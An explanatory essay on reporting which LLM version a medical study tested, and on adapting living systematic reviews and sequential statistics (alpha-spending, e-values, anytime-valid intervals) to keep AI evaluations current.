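Good reporting is feasible. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* reports the exact version and access dates of all six models it used and releases its prompts and code. It also warns that anyone who uses a different model should expect different results on some measures of emotion.

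### The dispute over pooled studies of "GPT-4"

Missing details also cause problems when reviewers combine studies. In a 2026 *JMIR AI* review of LLMs in mental health care, Leung and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis that pooled the results of four studies under "GPT-4" and four under "GPT-3.5". They reported that GPT-4 had higher sensitivity, meaning that it detected a larger share of true cases.

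In a letter to the journal that October, Zhang objected that "GPT-4" had covered several snapshots during the review period, so the pooled figure might not describe any system a clinician could use. Studies that said only "ChatGPT" were worse, because OpenAI had added GPT-4o to the free version in May 2024. Zhang also complained that the review ranked the two models in its abstract without mentioning that nobody had formally tested the difference. Zhang proposed listing each study's model version and test date, and checking the results for studies that gave no version. The publication dates of those studies would at least rule out later snapshots.

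The reviewers, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), replied in the same issue in *Authors’ Reply*. They pointed out that, contrary to the letter, they had collected model versions and test dates and listed them in an appendix, noting where the original authors gave no date. But they accepted the main criticism. They described the pooled figure as an average across several closely related models and agreed that it didn't show GPT-4 to be superior.

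The results varied widely between studies, and Johnson and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this variation came from the snapshots rather than from differences in prompts, patients or tasks. With only four studies per model, the reviewers might not have been able to separate these causes even with complete records, but they could at least have avoided pooling different snapshots.

### What the checklists ask for

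Both sides of the JMIR exchange recommend TRIPOD-LLM, a medical reporting guideline with 19 main items and 50 subitems. Gringras and Salahshoor think this and related guidelines leave out much of what determines a model's performance, so they drafted a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI.

Its first three items identify the system: the exact model identifier, the provider and means of access, and the dates of testing. In the next three, authors explain why they chose that tier of model, state what level of AI their claim covers, and describe any comparator. Items 7 to 11 cover the configuration: whether reasoning mode was on, how much reasoning the model could do, its tools, the surrounding software and the prompting strategy. In the last two, authors report the sampling settings and number of runs, and check that their conclusion fits their evidence.

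VERSIO-AI and MI-CLEAR-LLM both cover the version, test date, prompt and random variation. VERSIO-AI also covers the choice of tier, the reasoning settings, the surrounding software and the scope of the claim. For example, a team that tested a small, cheap model would fail item 5 if it presented the result as evidence about frontier models. None of the 13 item titles includes the date the model's training data ends, which Ko and colleagues did check. Readers need that date to judge the risk of contamination, which occurs when the training data contains test questions or answers.

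How much VERSIO-AI adds to TRIPOD-LLM is less clear. Gringras and Salahshoor say the snapshot and test date are outside TRIPOD-LLM's scope. Zhang, however, cites TRIPOD-LLM's item 6a as covering the model's name, version and snapshot date. If Zhang is right, VERSIO-AI's main additions are reporting the configuration and matching the claim to the model.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject papers that omit the exact version, the level of AI the claim concerns, or the reasoning mode where there is one. They estimate that authors could report these details in about two sentences. The separate VERSIO-AI specification sets a different minimum of the version and the test date, and they haven't yet reconciled the two. Any minimum should include the test date, because under a floating label it may be the only clue to which snapshot was tested.

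### Deciding which claims expire

A complete record of the system tested doesn't settle whether a conclusion still applies. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. In their reply to a critic, *Response to: Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs* (2026), Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues accept that studies of a single model, like their own February 2024 test of Claude 2, can date quickly. They recommend that future studies include plans for re-evaluation. Iacono proposes a six-step method for doing this that treats each claim in a paper separately.

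A hypothetical paper concludes that "LLMs fail at diagnosis". In March 2025, its researchers gave GPT-4o mini 200 written cases. It correctly diagnosed 104 (52%), below the 80% they had set as the lowest acceptable score. Accuracy dropped when a case left out one key symptom, and doctors who saw a wrong answer often accepted it.

Iacono would have the authors classify their claims first. Claims about what current models can do, or how a current product behaves, are likely to expire soonest. A single new model could overturn a claim such as "LLMs score below 80%". Error patterns, such as the trouble with missing symptoms, may outlast the scores. Findings about people often last longer still, although doctors might respond differently to a model that gives better explanations. The count of 104 out of 200 never expires, because it describes one snapshot on one occasion.

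Next, the authors record which system they tested and rewrite the conclusion to specify it: "In March 2025, the July 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o mini, queried once per case through OpenAI's developer interface without examples, tools or web search, named the correct diagnosis in 104 of 200 written cases." They report the prompt and sampling settings in the methods section.

In the third step, when a journal accepts the paper, the authors add a short note listing newer models and other relevant changes since the test, and the conclusions these might affect. This requires no new testing. If the journal accepted this paper in January 2026, the authors would mention GPT-5 and warn that the shortfall against the 80% standard might no longer hold.

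For important claims that are likely to change, Iacono recommends rerunning a small, preselected set of cases on a newer model. These should include the cases that could most easily change the conclusion, such as difficult or safety-critical ones. Such cases are deliberately unrepresentative, so they can't provide a new overall score. The researchers in this example could draw 50 cases at random to estimate that score. They could then add 20 emergencies, where a wrong answer would be dangerous, and 15 pairs of cases that differ only in whether they include the key symptom. They would finalize the list before seeing the new model's answers and report each group separately.

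Suppose the new model gets 45 of the 50 random cases right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%. This is enough to withdraw the general claim that LLMs fail at these cases, but not quite enough to show that the new model meets the 80% standard. Rerunning only the 96 cases that GPT-4o mini got wrong would be a mistake. Answers vary between runs, so even the old snapshot would probably get some of them right on a second attempt, which could look like progress. If the old snapshot is still available, the authors should rerun it on the same cases as the new model.

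Iacono presents the framework as an unvalidated proposal. Nobody has yet tested whether a small rerun predicts the result of a full one, or whether different people would classify the same claim the same way. Iacono applied the framework to the paper that introduced it, but that paper's findings were about publication records, so there was no model to rerun and the most demanding step remains untried.

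The fifth step is to leave the original analysis intact and publish the rerun as a dated supplement or new version, whether it strengthens, weakens or reverses the conclusion.

Finally, they set an update trigger. Iacono suggests a major new model from the same developer, the retirement of the tested one, a significant change to its tools or routing, or a fixed review date. After a silent update, only the review date would prompt a new check. If a provider returns probabilities, a team could add an automatic check like the one Chauvin and colleagues used, which they estimate would cost about 14 cents a year for each endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices. If that check showed a sudden jump, the team would rerun the chosen cases.

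## How living systematic reviews work in medicine

Medical researchers have worked with update triggers for more than a decade, mostly in systematic reviews. In a systematic review, researchers search databases with a published strategy, keep every study that meets their criteria, judge how far to trust each one, and combine the results, often in a meta-analysis. Doctors and guideline writers then rely on the review, even as new trials appear that it doesn't include.

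*Living Systematic Reviews* (Elliott, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reported that, in research on brain and spinal injuries, the median time from a study's publication to its inclusion in a published review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. It also cited an estimate that 23% of reviews not updated for two years lacked evidence that would substantially change their conclusions about a treatment's benefits or harms. The usual remedy was to revise the most outdated reviews first, but it was often hard to find authors for the revisions, and publishing each one took many months.

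Elliott and colleagues proposed the living systematic review, in which a team continually searches for new studies and updates the review with them. The team chooses and judges studies by the same standards as in an ordinary review, but it does a moderate amount of work all the time instead of a large amount every few years, and keeps one online document current. Elliott and colleagues warned from the start that repeating a significance test at every update would produce more false positives.

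### When a living review is worthwhile

Most questions don't need a living review. In *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review*, Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues (2024) describe their living review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking and give three conditions for starting one. The question must matter to people making decisions. The existing evidence must be uncertain, because another trial adds little to a settled question. New studies that could reduce the uncertainty must also be likely, because frequent searches are pointless if nobody is running trials.

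The e-cigarette question met all three conditions. Smoking is the leading preventable cause of illness and death worldwide, and doctors and policymakers wanted to know whether e-cigarettes help people quit. The few relevant randomised trials had tested outdated devices. The team rated the evidence for most outcomes as low or very low certainty on GRADE, a standard scale that runs from high to very low. The field was moving quickly, so better trials were likely.

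A German framework developed for reviews of COVID-19 vaccines adds the condition that the team has enough people to keep the review going (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026, *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature*).

### The monthly cycle

The e-cigarette review began in 2014 as an ordinary review for Cochrane, a non-profit organisation that reviews medical evidence. Before making it a living review in 2020, the team published a protocol, which is much like a preregistration. The protocol set out how often they would search for studies, what would trigger a new version, how they would tell readers about new studies between versions, and when they would consider stopping.

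At the start of each month, the team searches four databases for records added since the last search. Within a week, two people independently screen the titles and abstracts, then read the full text of anything that looks relevant. They sort the remaining records into new studies, studies still in progress, and further papers about studies already in the review. One trial can produce several papers, so this sorting keeps them from counting the same participants twice. When a trial is due to finish, they write to its investigators to ask for the findings.

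Two people then extract the data from each new study, again independently, and the team assesses its risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in the design distorted the result. They do this every month, even when they don't plan to publish, because it helps them judge whether a study matters and saves time later.

If the review team finds no new studies in a search, it reports that. If it finds new studies that don't affect the conclusions, it lists them publicly and holds the data for the next version. If the evidence gathered since the last version would change the conclusions, the team begins a full update, which it aims to put through peer review and publish within three months of the search.

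The monthly updates appear in a podcast, a spreadsheet and short briefing documents. The July 2026 briefing from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM, 2026) reports one new ongoing study and two further papers on studies already in the review. The searches had found seven new studies in the previous 15 months, so they found none in at least eight of those months.

This is a lot of work for seven studies. Three core researchers meet every week, and the full author team meets every six to nine months. For each full update, someone also has to coordinate the editors and authors, collect new conflict-of-interest forms and combine the monthly search records since the last version. Butler and colleagues warn that the time commitment is high. The workload varied widely in a set of pilot living reviews that Natarajan and colleagues describe. Teams screened between 3 and 300 records a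 month, and authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours.

By the time Butler and colleagues described their process, they had completed 30 monthly searches and three full updates of the review. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Livingstone-Banks et al., 2025), the version published in November 2025, covers 104 studies with 30,366 participants. According to CEBM, the team had added 54 of those studies, more than half, since the review became living about five years earlier.

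Even this team has trouble publishing quickly. The November 2025 version included search results only up to 1 March, more than eight months earlier. The next version came out on 26 August 2026 (Science Media Centre, 2026), and Cochrane describes its evidence as up to date to 1 January. Both gaps are far longer than the three months the team had aimed for. Readers can learn from the briefings which studies have appeared in the meantime, but not how including them would affect the combined results.

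### Choosing when to publish a new version

The e-cigarette team uses a conclusion-based trigger, so it publishes when new evidence changes the review's conclusions or their certainty, even if the main estimate stays the same. For example, if the existing trials favour e-cigarettes but the confidence interval is wide, a large new trial with a similar result could raise the certainty rating and justify an update, but a tiny one probably wouldn't. The team can check this by adding the new trial to the meta-analysis before deciding. It also considers an update when a study covers something earlier trials didn't, such as use in pregnancy or a newer device.

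Other teams publish at fixed intervals. Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) cite a survey in which 33 of 76 living reviews had a fixed schedule, with a median planned interval of three months. Their paper, *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, adapts a widely used reporting checklist to living reviews. Authors who follow the adapted checklist state their schedule or triggers and explain what changed in each version.

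A conclusion-based trigger saves authors and editors from producing versions that add nothing new. But if a review hasn't changed for a year, readers can't tell whether the team has checked the evidence every month or stopped looking. With a fixed schedule, anyone can see when an update is overdue, but important evidence may have to wait for the next date unless the team also allows early updates. One Cochrane team that Akl and colleagues quote planned to publish a new version at least every six months, or as soon as the certainty of the evidence changed.

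New evidence can also arrive while an update is in production. If the team restarts every time, it may never publish, but if it ignores everything new, it may publish a conclusion it knows is wrong. Butler and colleagues therefore set a short list of findings that would halt production, and they leave anything less important for the next version. The list includes evidence that would change the certainty or direction of the result on quitting smoking, and any new sign that e-cigarettes cause serious harm.

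### When to retire a living review

Murad and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, suggest four reasons to stop updating a review: the evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that matter to decisions; the question has become less important to patients, doctors, policymakers or researchers; no more studies are on the way; or the team has run out of money or people. They applied these triggers to their own review of a class of drugs for high-risk kidney cancer, then published a final update and retired it.

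For the first trigger, they recommend using GRADE instead of statistics alone. A pooled result can be statistically precise but untrustworthy if most of the trials were badly designed or tested the treatment on the wrong patients. More trials of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without fixing either problem.

In practice, teams often stop before the evidence is certain on every point. One team reviewing delayed antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections searched monthly from May 2017 until August 2022, when it judged the evidence reasonably certain. The e-cigarette team considered stopping in 2022 but continued, mainly because of uncertainty about safety. Some journals schedule this decision. The *BMJ* gives living reviews two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue, according to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*.

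### Why many living reviews were never updated

Cochrane published 25 living reviews on COVID-19, which seemed an ideal case for them because decisions were urgent, evidence was thin and hundreds of trials were under way. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports that by June 2023, 13 of the reviews had never been updated, eight had been updated once and four had been updated more than once. Six came with a promise of updates every four to six months, but only one of those was updated on schedule.

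De Silva and colleagues also looked for trials missing from the 16 reviews of treatment or prevention that were still officially living, by comparing the reviews with a list of randomised trials kept for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. The reviews had already included or considered 118 relevant trials and listed four more as awaiting assessment, but another 119 that seemed eligible were missing. The reviews' conclusions weren't necessarily wrong, and most of the review authors interviewed believed theirs still held. But only one review, of the antiviral Paxlovid, gave readers access to studies found after publication, so readers of the others couldn't check.

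Of the 12 reviews that were updated, six reported that their conclusions had changed in the latest version, two reported that they had not, and four didn't say. These 12 may be unrepresentative, because some teams updated only when they expected the conclusions to change. Still, it would be risky to assume that a review's conclusions still hold just because nobody has revised it.

Slow publication accounts for a large share of the missing trials. Forty-nine of the 119 came out after authors had submitted the latest version of a review to Cochrane but before Cochrane published it, so those versions were out of date on the day they appeared. Delays got much longer after October 2021, when Cochrane was reorganising its editorial work. Cochrane had published 18 of 19 earlier submissions within three months, but it published none of the 13 later ones that quickly, and ten of them took more than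 six months.

The other 69 appeared after the latest version was out. The researchers interviewed six authors, who between them had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews, and heard several reasons why reviews weren't updated. Funding ended, doctors went back to their normal jobs, and work that had felt urgent in 2020 became a burden. Some teams had to screen many poor studies that added nothing, and one retired its review for that reason. Others thought an update was unnecessary but had no easy way to say so in Cochrane's library. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews.

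Two of the three researchers had helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews, so they had little reason to exaggerate the failures. The pandemic may have made Cochrane's record look unusually bad, because teams started reviews in an emergency that later faded, but reviews elsewhere did no better. De Silva and colleagues cite an analysis of 213 living reviews on all subjects, only 38% of which had been updated.

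*The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) covers 76 living reviews from all publishers up to April 2021 and finds a median of two versions each, with a range from 1 to 19. In *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews*, Kahale, Elkhoury and colleagues (2022) sorted the 279 publications from these reviews by type and found 31 protocols, 138 partial updates, some of which might only list new studies, and only 46 full updates. The median therefore overstates how often the reviews were updated, since a protocol and a first edition could count as two versions.

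Among the 19 reviews with a planned interval and at least one update, the typical update had come only slightly late. But eight of the 19 had since gone more than three times their planned interval without another update. None of the 76 reviews carried a retirement notice. Teams seem to have kept to their plans for a while and then stopped updating without announcing it.

A well-supported team can run a living review on a very large scale. Natarajan and colleagues report that the Pan American Health Organization's review of possible COVID-19 treatments grew from 44 studies in April 2020 to 924 randomised trials after 48 updates. To work at this scale, a team needs long-term funding and a quick route to publication as well as a good protocol.

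### What language models have changed

Screening is the most obvious task to automate, since it involves reading thousands of abstracts to find a few relevant studies. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help review a literature that would have been very hard to cover by hand. They identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025, or about three a day. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and the rest used simulated scenarios or exam-style questions. Of the studies that used real patient data, only 19 were prospective randomised trials. OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models tested.

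In a review like this, the effect of a screening error depends on which studies it excludes. If the software wrongly left out 50 of the exam-style studies, the overall picture would hardly change, but leaving out five of the 19 randomised trials would remove about a quarter of the most important evidence.

The key measure is sensitivity, the share of eligible studies that the software keeps. In one living review that Natarajan and colleagues describe, GPT-4o kept every study that people later confirmed as eligible from the full text, and a simulation suggested it would cut screening work by 65% to 85%. It matched people's first judgments from titles and abstracts less well, with a sensitivity between 58% and 100% depending on the update. These mismatches matter less because human screeners keep many doubtful records at that stage and reject them later, so a model that drops such records early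 saves time without losing any evidence.

Extracting data is harder to automate safely. Another team had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus independently extract the same facts from papers. On new papers, the models agreed 87% of the time, and when they agreed they were right 94% of the time. When they disagreed, having each model critique the other's answer raised accuracy on those items from 40–50% to 76%. That gives an overall accuracy of about 92%, or one error in every twelve items. Having people check only the disagreements would save effort, but it would miss the roughly 5% of all items where both models gave the same wrong answer.

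These error rates come from models several generations old, so current models may do better. As with any other AI evaluation, a review team can't assume this. It would need to test its chosen model on records that people have already screened, and repeat the test whenever it changed models. Broad comparisons of models are scarce. Of the 18 studies that *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) lists, 11 tested only one or two models. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found that reports of good performance rarely came with safeguards that others could verify.

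Better screening would have helped the COVID-19 teams that were struggling with the volume of studies, but it would not have shortened the time that finished manuscripts waited at Cochrane, during which 49 trials appeared. Natarajan and colleagues cite a survey of 34 automated tools used in living reviews, only one of which dealt with publishing updates. If software finds new studies faster but editors take just as long, more evidence will accumulate between versions.

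### What carries over to AI

The three conditions for starting a living review fit many questions about AI. For example, people are already deciding whether to use chatbots for medical advice, the evidence is weak, and new studies appear every day. The monthly cycle and the triggers could also work for AI with little change, but it is difficult to decide what to do with the old studies.

Because a drug is the same substance in every trial, reviewers can usually combine a new trial's results with earlier ones to get a more precise estimate, and a sound trial from ten years ago is still useful evidence. But reviewers usually can't pool results for a new AI model with those for its predecessor, so a living review of AI has to retire old studies as well as add new ones.

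Medical reviewers have dealt with milder forms of this problem. E-cigarettes change from year to year, and early trials used devices that soon became outdated. Butler and colleagues treated this as "indirectness", GRADE's term for evidence about a somewhat different treatment, population or outcome from the one under review. They lowered their certainty and looked for trials of newer devices. With COVID-19, the antibody drugs stayed the same but the virus changed, so a drug that worked against one variant could fail against the next.

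The PRISMA-LSR checklist covers such decisions. Authors should explain why they excluded a study that an earlier version included, and say whether they applied any new methods to the older studies. Akl and colleagues looked for a published example of good practice on the second item and found none. AI reviewers can therefore adopt medicine's method for reporting the retirement of old studies, but medicine has little experience of doing this.

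An existing living review of AI shows how this gap matters. *Research on patient-facing chatbots based on large language models* (Johnson, Duin and colleagues, 2026) reviews chatbots in the care of older people. Its search ran up to 1 May 2025 and found nine eligible studies, and the review was published in March 2026. The studies were small, with 8 to 28 participants. Six used versions of GPT-3.5, one used GPT-4, one named its model as "ChatGPT 3.0", and one gave no version.

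The team plans to update the review after two years and revise the conclusions if new evidence fundamentally alters them, if the new studies sufficiently outnumber the old, if better research methods have emerged, or if the people using the review say it no longer meets their needs. Otherwise, the team will add any new studies to the list and leave the main conclusions unchanged. The team does not list the replacement or withdrawal of a model as a reason to revise the conclusions.

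Two years is a long interval for a living review. Cochrane used to recommend the same interval for ordinary reviews, and it is eight times the median interval planned in the survey that Akl and colleagues cite. If a new model family replaces the old one every six to nine months, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate, about three or four generations will pass between versions of the review. Johnson, Duin and colleagues chose the interval to make the next round more likely to find studies that go beyond small pilots, and they say it matches how long products in this field take to develop.

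That reasoning suits their main conclusion that nobody has yet shown whether these chatbots improve older people's care. Because this is a claim about the research, it still holds when OpenAI withdraws a model. A good trial would make it out of date, though, and under the current plan readers might not hear of the trial until 2028. A small team may well be able to search more often. The original search produced 1,228 separate records over more than seven years, or about 14 a month, though the current rate is probably higher.

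Suppose the team had a rule that only studies of current models could support findings about how well the chatbots work. None of the nine studies would qualify, and the review would have to report, accurately, that there is no direct evidence about the chatbots older people use now. The studies would still be worth keeping for other purposes, such as learning what older people find difficult about talking to a machine, though with lower certainty because the chatbots have changed.

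A living review of AI could keep a separate estimate for each model, or for each snapshot where the studies identify one. The triggers from Murad and colleagues could then apply to each estimate instead of to the whole review. For example, once nobody is likely to study GPT-3.5 again, the team could close that estimate, date it and leave it on record, while keeping the wider question about chatbots open. The team would search for studies of an important new model when it was released, and would check which conclusions still depended on an old model when it was withdrawn.

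The team would have to set these rules in advance. Otherwise it could retire an unfavourable study for using an old model while keeping a favourable one that was just as old.

Separate estimates for each model also rest on very little evidence. The 19 randomised trials that Chen, Alyakin and colleagues found were spread over almost four years, many medical tasks and several models. Most models will be replaced before they have had two comparable trials, so reviewers will often have nothing to pool. They could still combine studies across models to answer questions about differences within each study, such as whether people do worse with a chatbot than the chatbot does alone. But a living review may often be able to offer only a dated list of individual results on any particular model's performance.

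## Statistical errors from repeated updating

Every update of a living review or evaluation is another opportunity for a false positive (type I error). A team that compares two equally good chatbots once, at the usual significance level, has a 5% risk of one. If the team repeats the test as it collects more data and declares a winner the first time the result is significant, the risk grows with each test. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the risk for evenly spaced tests in a trial of two equally good treatments.

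| Number of tests | Risk when each test adds to the same data | Risk when each test uses new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |

The last column is calculated as 1 − 0.95^k, where k is the number of tests. This formula applies only if the tests are independent. Repeated tests on accumulating data overlap, since the tenth test includes all the data from the ninth. Their results therefore usually agree, and the risk of a false positive grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

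The chance of a false positive keeps growing with more looks. Pocock's figures reach 37% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. As data accumulate, the measured difference between two equal chatbots shrinks towards zero, but the difference needed for significance shrinks at about the same rate. With four times the data, a difference half as large is significant. The measured difference therefore keeps fluctuating relative to the threshold and eventually crosses it. Higgins, Whitehead and Simmonds (2010), in *Sequential methods for random-effects meta-analysis*, cite the same result for a meta-analysis that researchers update indefinitely with ordinary tests.

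Repeated looks at trial data were normal practice when Pocock wrote. In a survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 teams had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Accumulation bias

Updating causes a second problem when researchers use earlier results to decide which studies to do next. The studies available for pooling are then unrepresentative of those that might have existed. Ter Schure and Grünwald named this problem in *Accumulation Bias in meta-analysis* (2019) and illustrated it with a "Gold Rush", in which promising results attract more studies.

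In Ter Schure and Grünwald's Gold Rush example, researchers run first studies of 1,000 treatments, none of which works. By chance, about 25 studies will show a significant benefit, 25 will show significant harm and 950 will be inconclusive. Researchers follow up every significant benefit, one in ten inconclusive results and no significant harms, so 120 treatments get a second study. Of these, 25 (21%) began with a false positive, compared with 2.5% of the original thousand. A reviewer who pools each pair of studies with an ordinary test will get a significant result 10% of the time instead of 5%. After further rounds of selective follow-up, the figure for treatments with five studies is 53%. Ter Schure and Grünwald chose extreme follow-up rates to make the effect easy to see, so these numbers are not estimates for real research.

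The bias can also be downward. *ALL-IN meta-analysis for flexibility and validity in prospective and retrospective evidence synthesis* (Ter Schure, Amstutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a field where researchers run a third trial and a meta-analysis only if the first two trials disagree. Suppose the treatment works and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting this. The first two trials will disagree 32% of the time. When they do, one of them has missed the effect, so half of the early trials in these meta-analyses are false negatives, compared with 20% of early trials overall. The pooled estimate will therefore tend to be too low.

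Accumulation bias can arise without anyone hiding results, because the missing studies never took place. A more thorough search can't find them, though it might find the unwelcome results that publication bias leaves unpublished. Researchers could avoid accumulation bias only by ignoring past results when they plan new work, which would waste money and expose patients to needless trials. AI research probably has the same bias, because a startling result about a model is more likely to attract follow-up studies than a dull one.

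### Corrections that need a planned maximum

The oldest remedy for repeated looks is to require stronger evidence at each one. In Pocock's method, a team that plans five looks uses a significance level of 1.58% every time, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. For ten looks the level is 1.06%, and for 20 it is 0.75%. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of looks, would give 1% for five looks. This is stricter than necessary because each look reuses data from earlier ones.

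Pocock applied the method to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth analysis, tumours had responded in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.04, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the combinations were equally good. The team could have concluded that one combination was better if it had planned only one analysis, but not with five planned, and Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive.

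Alpha-spending is a more flexible version of the same idea. It treats alpha, the permitted type I error rate, as a budget. At each look, the team spends part of the budget according to how much of the planned data has arrived. Many plans spend very little early, when results are most erratic, and keep most of it for the end. The team can choose when to look as it goes along, but it must still state in advance how much data it will collect in total.

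Trial sequential analysis applies this to meta-analysis by treating the pooled trials as one large, unfinished trial. Reviewers calculate how many participants they need to confirm or rule out an effect of a given size, allowing for variation between trials. Until they reach that number, they use a wider confidence interval.

Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, show how this correction can change a conclusion. Four trials had tested whether cooling unconscious patients after a cardiac arrest saves lives. Together they suggested a 17% reduction in deaths, and the ordinary 95% interval for the relative risk ran from 0.70 to 1.00, at the edge of significance. For ten years, guidelines recommended cooling and nobody ran another such trial. But the four trials had recruited less than half of the 977 patients needed, and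 the corrected interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so cooling might have increased deaths. After a large fifth trial, the updated analysis suggested that a 17% reduction was unlikely. That trial compared cooling to 33°C with a milder 36°C, so it didn't settle whether controlling temperature is better than doing nothing.

The example also shows a weakness in the method, which bases a fixed budget on a maximum that changes with the data. When the fifth trial disagreed with the earlier ones, the estimated variation between trials rose, and the maximum number of patients required rose from 977 to 2,040. Higgins and colleagues say it is unclear how to proceed past the maximum, and they suggest keeping the last valid interval however much more evidence arrives. Under that rule, a living evaluation with no planned end would eventually reach the maximum and stop updating its interval.

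Statisticians also disagree about whether stopping rules make sense for meta-analysis. Some argue that they don't, because reviewers have no control over who runs the next trial. Higgins and colleagues reply that reviewers still decide whether to recommend more research, and should guard against basing that recommendation on a chance result. This is a good reason to correct for repeated looks, but it doesn't answer ter Schure and Grünwald's objection. The calculations assume that the series of trials stops only when the pooled result crosses the boundary, but real trials stop because of money, slow recruitment or someone else's results.

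### How e-values permit unlimited looks

An e-value measures evidence against a null hypothesis, such as "these two chatbots are equally good". Formally, it is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (Ter Schure and Grünwald, 2025) explains it as the winnings from a fair bet.

Suppose doctors compare answers from chatbots A and B, one question at a time, and pick the better answer. If the chatbots are equally good, each wins half the time. A gambler who suspects that A is better starts with €1, puts two-thirds of it on A and one-third on B, and gets back double the stake on the winner. The money is multiplied by 4/3 if A wins and by 2/3 if B wins. If the chatbots are equal, the average of these is exactly 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain or lose. The gambler then bets the whole amount in the same proportions on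 the next question. After A has won *a* times and B has won *b* times, the e-value is

$$E = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{a}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{b}$$

If A wins 21 of the first 28 questions, the gambler has about €24.60. For a 5% error rate, the team can reject the null hypothesis once the gambler's total reaches €20, which is 1 divided by 0.05.

A thought experiment with thousands of gamblers shows why the team can check the results after every question. Each gambler starts with €1, bets on pairs of equal chatbots, and stops on reaching €20, keeping the money. Every bet is fair, so the average holding across all the gamblers, including those who have stopped, stays at €1. If more than one gambler in 20 had ever reached €20, their money alone would push the average above €1. So the chance of *ever* reaching €20 is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. This result, called Ville's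 inequality, requires no maximum sample size or schedule of checks.

Ter Schure and Grünwald compare an ordinary significance test to staking everything on one outcome. A researcher who gets p = 0.06 has lost the whole stake and has nothing left to bet on further data. With e-values, a researcher whose evidence is inconclusive still has some money to bet. In their reanalysis of COVID-19 vaccine trials, a bet against the hypothesis that the vaccine was only 30% effective turned €1 into about €118 million for Pfizer's vaccine and €1.84 for CureVac's. The €1.84 is weak evidence, but it could be the starting stake for a later trial of the same vaccine.

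ALL-IN meta-analysis combines trials by multiplying their e-values. It also protects the error rate against accumulation bias, which can arise when researchers start a second trial only because the first looked promising. They are like a gambler who keeps playing after a win, and the next bet is still fair.

The same reasoning gives an anytime-valid interval, a confidence interval whose stated coverage holds however often the analysis is updated. In effect, the analyst bets separately against each possible effect size, and the interval contains the sizes not yet ruled out.

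### The BCG trials and the price of flexibility

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers around the world tested whether BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, also protected healthcare workers against the coronavirus. Infections came in waves and new trials kept joining, so nobody could plan the total sample size. Their collaboration therefore used ALL-IN meta-analysis.

By 2022 it had pooled seven trials. The hazard ratio, which is the infection rate with the vaccine divided by the rate without it, was 0.98, so the vaccine seemed to make almost no difference. The standard error was 0.084 on the logarithmic scale. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side:

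$$0.98 \times e^{\pm 1.96 \times 0.084} \approx 0.83 \text{ to } 1.16$$

The anytime-valid interval uses a multiplier of 3.037 instead, which gives 0.76 to 1.27 with the unrounded standard error. Five of the seven trials had stopped recruiting early, and ter Schure and colleagues can't tell whether disappointing results contributed, but the wider interval is valid even if they did.

The collaboration had chosen a hazard ratio of 0.8, or a 20% reduction in infections, as the smallest benefit of interest. The ordinary interval rules out a benefit that large, but the wider anytime-valid interval doesn't. The team would need roughly 2.4 times as much data to make the anytime-valid interval as narrow as the ordinary one. The anytime-valid method has less power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect with a given amount of data.

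Early stopping offsets some of this increase in sample size. Ter Schure and colleagues say that the average number of participants needed to reach a conclusion isn't much larger, because some questions are settled sooner. They report that by the end of 2020, before any trial had finished, interim data from two of the BCG trials supported a conclusion of no clinically relevant benefit. But a team that never stops early still needs the full increase.

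The method gives unnecessarily wide intervals when there is nothing left to update. Ter Schure and colleagues give the example of tecovirimat, a drug for mpox. Five trials started under a common protocol from the World Health Organization, each independently of the others' results. The outbreak then ended, two trials found no relevant effect, and further trials became unlikely. Because the set of trials was closed and had never been influenced by earlier results, an ordinary interval is valid and narrower. The same is true of a one-off test of an AI model with a fixed number of questions.

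### Sequential methods in AI evaluation

AI researchers have started to use these methods, partly to reduce computing costs. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), Khosravi and Huo measured how often repeated looks at a leaderboard lead to false claims about rank. They simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times during each run. The usual methods for putting confidence intervals on ranks produced at least one false claim in 30% or 51% of runs, depending on the test. With a single planned look, the same methods produced false claims in under 4% of runs. Their own method, which uses e-values, produced them in 1.6% of runs, even with 200 looks.

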